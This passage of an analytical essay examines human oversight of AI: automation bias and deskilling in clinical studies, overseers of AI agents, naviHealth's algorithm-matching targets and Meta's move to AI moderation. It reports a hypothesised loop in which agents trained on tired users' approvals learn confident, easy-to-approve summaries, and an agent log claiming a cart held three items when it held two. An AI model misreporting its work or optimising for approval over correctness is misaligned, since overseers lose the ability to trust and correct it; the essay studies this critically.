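The form of the advice also affects how often reviewers follow it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either without help or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, a model released in 2023. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists who saw a ranked list of five possibilities adopted the top one 80% of the time, while those who saw a single diagnosis or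 step-by-step reasoning adopted the wrong answer about 30% of the time.

Step-by-step reasoning also raised the radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no help, while the other two formats did not improve it significantly. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors. However, GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave a single answer (75%) or a ranked list (65% for its top choice). When the researchers compared only cases in which the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant effect. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the model's better answers.

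People can also agree with a wrong answer without deferring to it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only some of them. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not. The difference was not statistically significant. If the estimates are about right, more than two thirds of the matching errors would have happened anyway, because the cases led the doctors and the AI to the same wrong diagnosis. These shared errors raise a reviewer's agreement score just as deference does.

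The doctors in this experiment still did better with the assistant. They included a correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

There is less evidence from real clinics, but it is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which researchers compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. They found no detectable differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment. They took this as strong evidence that the doctors had not simply adopted the chatbot's assessments, though they would have found the same result if the doctors had ignored the chatbot.

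### The ironies of automation

These experiments measure how people respond to a machine over a few hours or days, while the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge was concerned with what happens over a career. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she observed that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. An operator who rarely does the work loses the skill to do it, but needs that skill in the most difficult situations. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi make the same point about AI in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), arguing that the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in.

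If Bainbridge was right, agreement scores should drift upwards even among conscientious reviewers, because people don't object to mistakes they can no longer recognise.

The best-known recent test comes from colonoscopy. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Four Polish centres introduced an AI tool for detecting polyps in late 2021. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations that doctors carried out without the tool in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. According to Zhou's summary in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), the detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

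That is what Bainbridge would have predicted, but the study was observational and the arrival of AI was not the only change. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre, notes that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests the doctors may only have changed their habits.

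Zhou adds that the patients differed before and after, and that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the instrument, which can strongly affect what they find. The decline persisted after Budzyń's team adjusted for several differences between patients, but other differences probably remained. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after.

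Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) raise another objection in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They accept the decline but call it "skill reallocation" rather than a loss. When a tool reliably handles part of a task, doctors practise that part less and attend to something else, such as making sure they have inspected the whole surface of the bowel. In their view this becomes unsafe only if hospitals let doctors lose the abilities they need when the AI is missing or misleading. Doctors need those same abilities to check an AI.

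Budzyń and two colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter. They also raised the possibility that the randomised trials in which AI improved detection had overstated its benefit. If working with AI makes doctors worse without it, the unaided doctors in those trials may have been performing below their former standard. The same distortion could affect any organisation that tests its AI against reviewers who have used it for years.

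*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no lasting loss of skill. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 29.7% of examinations before they had an AI tool, 31.5% while they used it and 30.0% after the researchers took it away. However, some of the less experienced doctors performed few examinations in the last phase, and ordinary improvement with practice could have hidden a loss.

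Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations during the same weeks, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. That would be good news for a hospital whose system breaks down for a month, but it would do little for reviewers, who work beside the AI every day.

### The case for taking people out

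If people accept a machine's bad advice, an organisation might do better to let the machine decide alone. The broadest evidence for this is *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone that pooled 106 experiments. On average, people and AI working together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, cite this result as a reason to design oversight better, but it could equally be used to justify removing human oversight.

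The comparison is demanding because a combination can outperform people alone and still do worse than the AI alone. The results also varied by task. The losses came from tasks in which people had to make a decision, and results were significantly better when the task was to create something, such as a piece of text. The combination outperformed both people and the AI when people alone were better than the AI alone, but adding people made the results worse when the AI was stronger.

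The finding about creative work has little relevance to most reviewers, because approving or rejecting an output is a decision. The exception for stronger humans is more relevant, because it means that review is most likely to help where the reviewer is better at the task than the machine. An organisation therefore has to keep testing whether its reviewers are still better as its AI improves.

Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz examined why combining human and AI judgment disappoints in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an experiment with professional radiologists. Giving the radiologists more information about the patient improved their diagnoses, but giving them an AI's predictions did not reliably help. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own opinion. They also treated it as independent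 evidence, although it partly reflected signs they had already noticed in the image. The researchers concluded that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is usually best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, rather than to a radiologist with AI assistance.

Giving the machine too little weight is the opposite of automation bias, and it can waste much of the help a model could provide. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) report a randomised trial in which fifty doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored a median of 76% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The doctors gained little from the model even though, on its own, it scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors with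 conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* calls the trial sobering for supporters of collaboration between people and AI.

People can be too quick or too slow to accept a machine's answer, depending on the machine and the task. An organisation that looks only at agreement will notice only when they are too slow, because doctors who disregard a better model get a deservedly low score, but radiologists who copy wrong grades get a high one.

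Written cases also favour the machine somewhat, because they give it everything the doctor knows. A real patient may have the equivalent of Meehl's broken leg, a decisive fact that nobody entered into the system. Agarwal's radiologists did better with more information about the patient, which suggests that people can use such facts well. This supports sending people the cases where they are likely to know something the machine doesn't, but not having them check every case.

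### People who oversee AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from much of the same research. They want organisations to keep human overseers and redesign the systems that wear them down. They focus on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks such as writing and running code or buying tickets on a website. An agent may ask its user to approve one action after another until the user stops reading the requests. It also produces plans, reasoning and records of its actions faster than anyone can check them. A user who seldom needs to step in loses track of what the agent is doing and then has trouble noticing when something goes wrong.

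Mitchell and colleagues also describe how this could reinforce itself. Developers often evaluate agents by signals from users and may use those signals for further training. If a tired user approves a plan because it reads well, and the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve. These make the next user less careful. The approval rate would rise with each round of training, whether or not the agent's work had improved. They present this loop as a possibility and report no experiment demonstrating it.

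They suggest that organisations watch for overseers disagreeing less over time, which may mean they are giving in. They also suggest that organisations plant known errors to see whether overseers still notice them.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed some of these difficulties in small studies of 12 people each. One participant asked an agent to add a pizza to an online shopping cart, then decided to order garlic puffs and fries too. The agent's log listed all three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. In a later study, the researchers gave participants an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Participants who accepted a wrong answer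 often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that the harm to people's thinking is modest and will fade as they get used to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person is expected to authorise. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. The difference between the two tools is real, but much of their evidence for the harm consists of users' own accounts and an early study of brain activity during essay writing. Neither shows how many errors an experienced overseer will miss after a year.

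Mitchell and colleagues partly agree that better explanations and records would solve the problem, but they argue that a worn-out overseer will not read explanations closely and may trust a system more merely because it offers them. In Spitzer's experiment, radiologists did best when they could follow the model's reasoning, but in Grunde-McLaughlin's, a clearer interface left people more confident in the errors they missed. Neither experiment tested reviewers after months of approvals.

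The last objection is that human oversight will become obsolete as developers get better at aligning AI with what people want. Mitchell and colleagues respond that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on human preferences cannot replace oversight if the people giving those preferences are inattentive. That is a good answer to anyone who expects AI to stop making mistakes, but an AI can pass the break-even point long before it stops making them, and developers cannot tell from tired reviewers' approvals whether it has. Mitchell and colleagues accept training on preferences as part of oversight only if developers check the approvals against an independent measure of how well people are overseeing the system.

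## Insurance reviewers told to match an algorithm's forecast

Automation bias can lead reviewers to agree with a machine, but an employer can also make agreement an explicit goal. naviHealth, which manages care for American health insurers, set such a goal for staff who reviewed how long patients should stay in nursing homes. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the medical news site STAT revealed the practice in a 2023 series, which the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints. naviHealth scored reviewers against an algorithm's forecast of each stay, so approving care beyond the forecast worsened a reviewer's score even if the patient needed it.

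### The forecast and the decision

naviHealth works for Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the public programme for older and disabled Americans. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days in a skilled nursing facility after three days in hospital. naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how many days a patient will stay. Staff enter the patient's diagnosis, other medical problems, age, living situation and physical abilities, such as how much help the patient needs to get to the toilet. The software finds similar patients in a database of 6 million and returns an expected length of stay, along with estimates of therapy needs and likely recovery.

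Whether the insurer should keep paying is a separate question, which depends largely on whether this patient still needs daily skilled care that only a nursing facility can practically provide. naviHealth employs nurses and therapists to look into this. STAT calls them case managers, and the company calls them care coordinators. According to a court filing by naviHealth's owner, UnitedHealth Group (*Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses*, 2026), coordinators can approve a longer stay but cannot refuse one. If they are unsure that the care is necessary, they refer the case to a medical director, a physician who makes the decision. In early 2026 naviHealth had about 1,500 coordinators reviewing continued stays and 122 medical directors.

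Coordinators often know things that the forecast leaves out. An association of nursing homes told a Senate inquiry about a patient who was prescribed intravenous medicine for 16 days beyond the 13.2-day stay that nH Predict forecast. The prescription is a "broken leg" in Meehl's sense, because Medicare counts intravenous treatment as skilled care. The plan did not cover the extra days.

In 2021, coordinators complained internally about similar denials. A supervisor told them that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A naviHealth manager told Ross and Herman that the company was unaware of these complaints and trains its physicians to read every document in a case.

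### From 3% to 1%

UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in May 2020. Internal documents show that in 2022 the company told coordinators to keep patients' stays within 3% of the forecast length, and that in 2023 it cut the margin to less than 1%. Former employees said they could be disciplined, and possibly fired, for missing the target. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, lost her job in 2023 partly for missing performance goals that included this one. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload.

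One coordinator's patient, a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder and heart failure, had a forecast of 17 days. One percent of 17 days is about four hours, and 3% is about 12 hours. If naviHealth had applied its target to him alone, one extra day would have put his stay about 6% over the forecast, missing both a 1% and a 3% target.

The 1% target applied to a coordinator's patients as a group, so patients whose forecasts added up to 100 days could stay 101 days between them. This coordinator had 27 patients. If they all had 17-day forecasts, the target would allow four extra days for the whole group, and one case of pneumonia could use up all four.

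Early departures could offset longer stays in a coordinator's figures. The 2023 target included "short stays", such as those of patients who quickly went back to hospital. If naviHealth counted these stays at their actual length, a patient forecast to stay 17 days but readmitted after five would have improved the coordinator's figures by 12 days.

UnitedHealth told STAT that naviHealth neither uses a tool to deny care nor gives employees incentives to deny it. It said medical directors make every adverse decision and follow Medicare's criteria. naviHealth added that the target was one of several measures and did not apply to any individual patient's care, and that supervisors looked into why when someone missed it. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* quotes a spokesman calling the predicted lengths of stay "estimates only", but a 1% margin requires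 far more precision than an estimate of someone's recovery can have.

This reasonably answers the charge that software issues denials by itself. It is less convincing about the coordinators, because they decide which cases reach a physician who can deny coverage. A coordinator who would otherwise approve five more days, but has no spare days left, has a reason to refer the case instead. UnitedHealth Group also acknowledges that nH Predict helps set the dates on which coordinators review whether a patient should leave, though it says coordinators have the final say over the schedule.

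There were legitimate reasons to want shorter stays. Nursing homes had long made money by keeping patients as long as possible, and most patients would rather be at home. Several former employees found the algorithm useful and objected only to how managers applied it. But from its earliest days, long before it set the 3% target, naviHealth had also offered insurers a share of the savings. The company wanted patients out sooner to save money, and the target made that a personal goal for each coordinator.

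The former employees said they had lost the freedom to use their own judgement, though the target did not replace the coordinators and naviHealth's clinical workforce grew after the takeover.

### How the target hid the forecast's errors

To test nH Predict, naviHealth would have to compare the algorithm's forecasts with how long patients needed care. The company could not point STAT to any peer-reviewed study that had checked its predicted discharge dates against patients' outcomes. It has records of how long patients stayed, but these are a poor measure of how long they needed care once staff are working to make each stay match its forecast.

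Suppose six patients all have forecasts of 17 days, and their coordinator has to meet the 1% target:

| Patient | Forecast days | Days needed | Days recorded under the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 | 12 | 12 |
| B | 17 | 12 | 12 |
| C | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| D | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| E | 17 | 28 | 22 |
| F | 17 | 28 | 23 |
| Total | 102 | 114 | 103 |

If every patient stayed as long as they needed to, the total would be almost 12% over the forecast, and the company could see that its forecasts were too short. With the target, the total is only just under 1% over, so the forecasts look excellent even though patients E and F have lost 11 days of care between them.

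The target hides statistical bias because it limits the total. Some of the scatter between patients is still visible in this example, where recorded stays range from 12 to 23 days. If coordinators treat each forecast as a deadline, as former employees said managers wanted, most of that scatter disappears too.

The errors could also carry over into later forecasts. If naviHealth adds these records to its database, the software will compare the next patient like E with somebody who left after 22 days. The company says the database includes other Medicare Advantage members but has not disclosed its exact sources, so outsiders cannot tell how much this happens. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies algorithmic bias, told Ross and Herman that length of stay "is not some biological variable". Some patients leave because they cannot pay or have poor insurance, and an algorithm trained on their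 stays will treat those departures as normal.

Stays did not match the forecasts perfectly. One group of coordinators met the 1% target early in 2023 but exceeded it in the summer, and successful appeals helped add tens of thousands of days to stays that year. Such overruns could mean that the forecasts were too short or that nursing homes were keeping patients too long. Managers could have investigated which it was, but according to Lynch, a supervisor instead told her that her patients appealed too often.

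The company could still learn something about the forecasts from what happened after discharge. If patients who left on the forecast date returned to hospital more often than similar patients who stayed longer, that would suggest the forecast stays were too short.

### *Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

In November 2023 several patients and the families of others, including the estate of Gene Lokken, filed a proposed class action in a federal court in Minnesota. They allege that UnitedHealth used the nH Predict algorithm in place of physicians and disciplined employees who departed from its forecasts. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed two contract claims to continue. Those claims concern whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage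 decisions.

The dispute over evidence now includes the coordinators' target. UnitedHealth offered documents showing that medical directors' pay does not depend on how many requests they approve or deny. It argued that coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant because coordinators cannot deny care. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, rejected that argument. It requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators, going back to November 2017, before the company began using nH Predict for its own members. UnitedHealth must also produce records of its internal AI Review Board and any savings it projected from buying naviHealth. It does not have to produce the algorithm's source code.

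The order settles only what the plaintiffs may see and leaves open whether nH Predict determined coverage. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to certify the class and set a trial-ready date of about December 6, 2027. In August 2026 the two sides were disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices filed with regulators. The plaintiffs say in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026) that members overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the review they were promised.

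The March order also cites *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. According to Healthcare Dive's summary, UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. The increase is a reason to look closely at UnitedHealth's practices, but it does not measure the effect of the 3% target. The figures count requests that the insurer refused in advance, whereas the coordinators' target applied to patients already in a nursing home. Much of the period also came before the target.

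### What a 90% reversal rate measures

The plaintiffs also allege that nH Predict has a "90% error rate", as quoted in AGG's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*. The American Council on Science and Health's *The AIgorithm That Said No* explains that this figure is the share of appealed denials that the insurer or a federal judge reversed. *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), by the plaintiffs' lawyers Riebel, Asp and colleagues, puts that share at over 80% for care refused in advance.

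Both figures leave out everyone who did not appeal. The plaintiffs say only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. On that basis, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals, and 180 of them would succeed. Those 180 denials would be known to be wrong, but nobody would have checked the 99,800 that went unchallenged, so the true share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

Even a low error rate could produce a 90% reversal rate. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 denials are wrong, and 180 of the wrongly denied patients appeal, along with 20 who were correctly denied. Then 90% of appeals would succeed, although only 2% of denials were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate, but many of them never do.

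The 0.2% appeal rate is also a poor guide to nursing home stays that insurers cut short. Ross and Herman report more than 227,000 fast-track appeals against the ending of rehabilitation services across Medicare Advantage in 2022. If those were 0.2% of all such decisions, insurers would have ended coverage more than 113 million times in a year, in a programme with about 31 million members. Even a higher appeal rate would leave the share of wrong denials very uncertain. If 10% of patients appealed and 90% of them won, that share could be anywhere from 9% to 99%, depending on how many of the patients who didn't appeal were wrongly denied.

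Appeal decisions can also be wrong. Dolores Millam broke a leg in 2020, and her doctor told her to keep weight off it for at least six weeks. nH Predict forecast a stay of 15 days, and UnitedHealthcare stopped paying soon after that. Millam lost two appeals before a judge ordered the insurer to pay for her treatment in full. If she had given up after the second, her denial would have been counted as correct in the statistics.

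An error rate for denials would not be the algorithm's error rate, because nH Predict forecasts a number of days of care and a physician issues the denial. A reversal shows that a patient still qualified for care when payment stopped, but forecasts that are too long rarely lead to appeals.

An insurer could also lower its reversal rate without making better decisions. By December 2022, UnitedHealthcare had a group studying whether machine learning could predict which post-acute cases patients would appeal and win, according to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims*. The company could use such predictions to correct doubtful denials before issuing them. But if it approved care only for the patients most likely to appeal, reversals would fall while equally deserving patients who did not appeal would still be denied care.

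### Rules on algorithms and coverage

Since January 2024, a federal rule has required Medicare Advantage insurers to judge medical necessity from each patient's circumstances, not from an algorithm that ignores them. The agency that runs Medicare told STAT that insurers may still use software to predict a patient's length of stay, but may not end care based on the prediction alone. A qualified clinician must first reassess the patient.

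California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, similarly bars health insurers' software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must make that decision. The software also must not base its determinations solely on data about groups of patients or replace clinicians' decision-making. The law probably has little effect on cases like Lokken's, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans.

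These requirements concern the grounds for a decision and who makes it, and neither measure expressly prohibits a target like naviHealth's. Regulators might argue that a 1% margin prevents staff from considering patients individually, but they would need the insurer's performance records to show it. A denial can carry a physician's signature and cite the correct Medicare criteria even if the coordinator referred the case to protect a performance score.

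## Content moderators at Meta and YouTube

naviHealth scored its coordinators against an algorithm's forecast, while Facebook scored its contract moderators in 2019 against other people. The company, which now calls itself Meta, told Cognizant and its other contractors to put "accuracy" ahead of every other measure, and set a target of 95%. By 2026 Meta was handing much of the same work to AI and defending the change with another comparison, in which AI made fewer mistakes than people. Both numbers depend on who decides what counts as a mistake.

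### A score based on 55 posts

A moderator in Phoenix made about 1,500 decisions a week, according to Newton, and Facebook randomly selected 50 or 60 of them for an audit. An auditor, also employed by Cognizant and paid $1 an hour more, judged those posts again. Full-time Facebook employees then checked some of the auditor's decisions, and the accuracy score was based on both rounds. "Accuracy is only judged by agreement," said Miguel, the moderator who gave the example of the heroin sale.

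Moderators had to decide whether each post broke the rules and, if it did, select the rule it broke. A moderator who correctly removed a post but selected the wrong rule lost accuracy, as did one who left up a video of a murder. Recording the rule was useful to Facebook, which publishes figures on each type of violation. But from a single score that combines both decisions, a manager can't tell whether a moderator is leaving harmful posts up or removing them under the wrong rule.

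Moderators also had several places to look for the right answer. Facebook had public guidelines, a longer internal version and 15,000 words of commentary called "Known Questions". It changed or clarified its rules almost daily. Miguel spent less than 30 seconds on each post. He could ask a more experienced colleague for help, but that took time, and managers wanted an explanation if his daily total fell into the 200s.

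Even with clear rules and plenty of time, 55 audits are too few to score one person fairly. Suppose auditors would agree with a certain moderator on exactly 95% of all posts. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays from the true rate by chance, is

standard error = √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 55) = 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points

Scores usually fall within two standard errors of the true rate, so this moderator could score about six points too high or too low by luck alone, though no score can exceed 100%. The weekly score would land between 89% and 100% about 98% of the time.

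With 55 audits, two disagreements give a score of 96.4% and three give 94.5%, so the third one puts a moderator below the target. The next table shows how often that would happen:

| Moderator's true agreement rate | Share of weeks below 95% |
|---|---|
| 98% | 10% |
| 95% | 52% |
| 92% | 83% |

A moderator whose true accuracy is exactly on target would miss the target in more than half of all weeks, and one who is three points short would still meet it about one week in six. Facebook could have removed most of this noise by scoring moderators over a longer period. Over three months, a moderator would accumulate about 715 audits, which would shrink the margin of error from six points to 1.6. But moderators told Newton that Cognizant could fire people for a handful of errors a week.

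A larger sample doesn't correct for the auditor's mistakes. Suppose a moderator and an auditor each make the right yes-or-no decision 96% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 92.3% of the time (0.96² + 0.04²). Cognizant's score was about 92% when Newton was reporting, so its moderators could have been right more than 95% of the time and still have missed the target. They could also have been less accurate than that, because people tend to misjudge the same difficult posts, and shared mistakes count as agreement.

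A moderator who wanted to keep the job therefore had to predict what the auditor would decide. Facebook expanded its workforce from 4,500 moderators in May 2017 to about 15,000 at the end of 2018, largely in response to criticism that it removed too little content.

### Meta's case for AI

In May 2025, Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* reported that large language models were starting to outperform humans in some policy areas. Meta was already using the models to remove posts from reviewers' queues when they were highly confident that the posts were harmless.

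Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. Within months it halved its mistakes in the United States, partly by switching off the automated systems that made too many of them and by requiring more certainty before it removed a post. In some cases it added layers of review. Meta did this without replacing its reviewers, though the automated systems it switched off were presumably among its worst.

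In December 2025, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct worldwide, a measure the company calls enforcement precision. Meta also described a test in which language models detected celebrity impersonators better than its existing automation and human reviewers did. It planned to move to the new models over the next few years and to use less human review wherever they could do the work.

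In March 2026, Meta said in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (2026) that it would deploy new AI systems once they "consistently perform better than our current methods" and would rely less on outside contractors. People would still write the rules, train and evaluate the AI, decide appeals over disabled accounts and handle reports to the police. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one company that had supplied moderators.

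Meta's condition for deployment is an exit criterion. Unlike a score for matching the AI, it requires comparing both people and AI with some other standard.

In early results, AI found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Each day, it also stopped 5,000 attempts to steal people's login details that no review team had caught. In one case, AI detected that somebody had logged in to an account from a new location, changed its password and edited the profile. Each action looked harmless to a reviewer, but together they suggested a takeover.

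User reports of fake accounts for the most impersonated celebrities fell by over 80%. This result is especially useful because the public makes the reports, so neither Meta's reviewers nor its AI decided what counted as success. Impersonation suits such a test because somebody knows for certain whether an account is fake, whereas no one can be as sure whether a joke counts as hate speech.

By June, language models had taken over about half of Meta's requests for human review, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Financial Times. Meta wanted AI to handle at least 90% of moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. In its tests, the models made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations.

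### What the 13% figure leaves open

Finding more violations while making fewer mistakes is harder than doing only one of these. Any system can find more violations by removing posts on weaker evidence, but it will also remove more harmless posts. Suppose reviewers correctly remove 1,000 posts and wrongly remove 100. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, an AI with Meta's results would correctly remove 1,100 and wrongly remove 87. About 92.7% of its removals would be correct, compared with 90.9% of the reviewers' removals. Meta could not get that result by making the system stricter or more lenient.

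However, the figures mean little without a reference standard, and Meta has described its standard only in general terms. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta says it compares the AI's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers". These reviewers probably know the rules better than a new contractor does, but they may also share habits and blind spots that the AI could pick up. According to heise online, the models learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions, including decisions on appeals. If similar people supply both the training examples and the test answers, the AI has an advantage over any moderator who sees things differently.

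Suppose that experienced reviewers misjudge 30 of 1,000 test posts because they don't know the local slang, and are right about the other 970. A local moderator gets all 30 right, while an AI trained on the experienced reviewers' decisions copies their mistakes:

| | Local moderator | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements over the 30 slang posts | 30 | 0 |
| Mistakes on the other 970 posts | 70 | 87 |
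| Mistakes according to the test | 100 | 87 |
| Real mistakes | 70 | 117 |

The test would show that the AI makes 13% fewer mistakes than the moderator when it actually makes 67% more. Nothing suggests that Meta's tests were this inaccurate, and such an error could not have produced the improvement in user reports of impersonation. But outsiders cannot rule out such an error unless Meta publishes how it settles disagreements between moderators and experienced reviewers.

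Meta acknowledges in *Precision metric* that the people who label its samples sometimes make mistakes. When it measures precision, two people may therefore judge the same post, with a third to break ties. If the first two make the same mistake, it still enters the reference standard.

Meta's own reports show how much labels depend on the reviewers who assign them. In the third quarter of 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity and graphic violence (their estimated share of what users view) rose on both Facebook and Instagram. Meta attributed this largely to better reviewer training and procedures, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples. The same thing happened on Instagram the next quarter, when the measured prevalence of nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. If better training can raise a measured rate by about half, a 13% gap between AI and people might also depend on who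 labelled the test.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that, from the next report onwards, AI would also help measure prevalence, which is Meta's estimate of what its enforcement has missed. An AI that enforces the rules and an AI that looks for missed violations could overlook the same posts, especially if both use the same model, making prevalence look lower than it is. Regular checks by people would guard against this, so Meta needs some independent reviewers even if its AI is better than they are on average.

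Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, but this doesn't show how accurate they are in each language. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes, 90 in widely spoken languages and 10 in others. If AI makes 20% fewer mistakes in the first group but 50% more in the second, it makes 72 and 15, for a total of 87, or 13% fewer overall. Meta has not broken down the 13% by language in its public statements, so speakers of smaller languages cannot tell whether they are better or worse off.

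The figures also don't measure how much harm each mistake does. Removing a joke is usually a nuisance, but removing a video of police violence may destroy evidence, and leaving up a fraudulent advert may cost someone their savings.

Wrongful removals also rise if the company removes more posts at the same precision, as Meta's *False Positive Volume* points out. In the earlier example, reviewers who remove 10,000 posts at 90.9% precision get about 910 wrong. An AI that removes 20,000 posts at 92.7% gets about 1,470 wrong, although it is more accurate. The AI also removes far more posts that do break the rules, so whether the public gains depends on how serious those violations are.

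Automated mistakes can also happen all at once. Meta said that a bug more than doubled its wrongful removals during a very brief period in late 2025. Human moderators err in slightly different ways, so a thousand of them would be unlikely to start making the same mistake at the same time.

If Meta's contractors still judge each post in under 30 seconds, as Miguel did, the 13% gap between them and the AI partly reflects how rushed they are. The figures also compare the AI with people working in its place, so they don't measure how many mistakes a person would catch by checking the AI's decisions.

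### What Meta's employees reported

In late November 2026 the Guardian published complaints from people inside Meta, which Harrison Dupré's *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026) summarises. Employees described "skeleton teams", some at about half their former size, and said the AI often removed harmless posts because it missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Users whose posts it removed found it harder to reach anyone who could help. One employee repeatedly tried to contact certain teams about a problem, then found that Meta had disbanded them.

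Meta replied that its "latest tests" showed AI making 13% fewer mistakes than people while finding 10% more violations. Ekonomichna Pravda's *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом* reports that Meta gave the same figures in June, when it called the tests preliminary. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that in the meantime Meta told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. If the figures came from tests of Gemini, they are weak evidence about Muse Spark. If Meta repeated the tests with Muse Spark, getting exactly the same two figures would be a coincidence.

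The employees could be right about what they saw even if Meta's figures are correct. They mostly hear about the cases that go wrong, and AI might do worse in some languages while doing better on average. In June, heise online reported their complaint that Meta lacks adequate measures of the AI's performance, which Meta rejects. This complaint is more serious because it concerns how anyone would know whether the AI works well.

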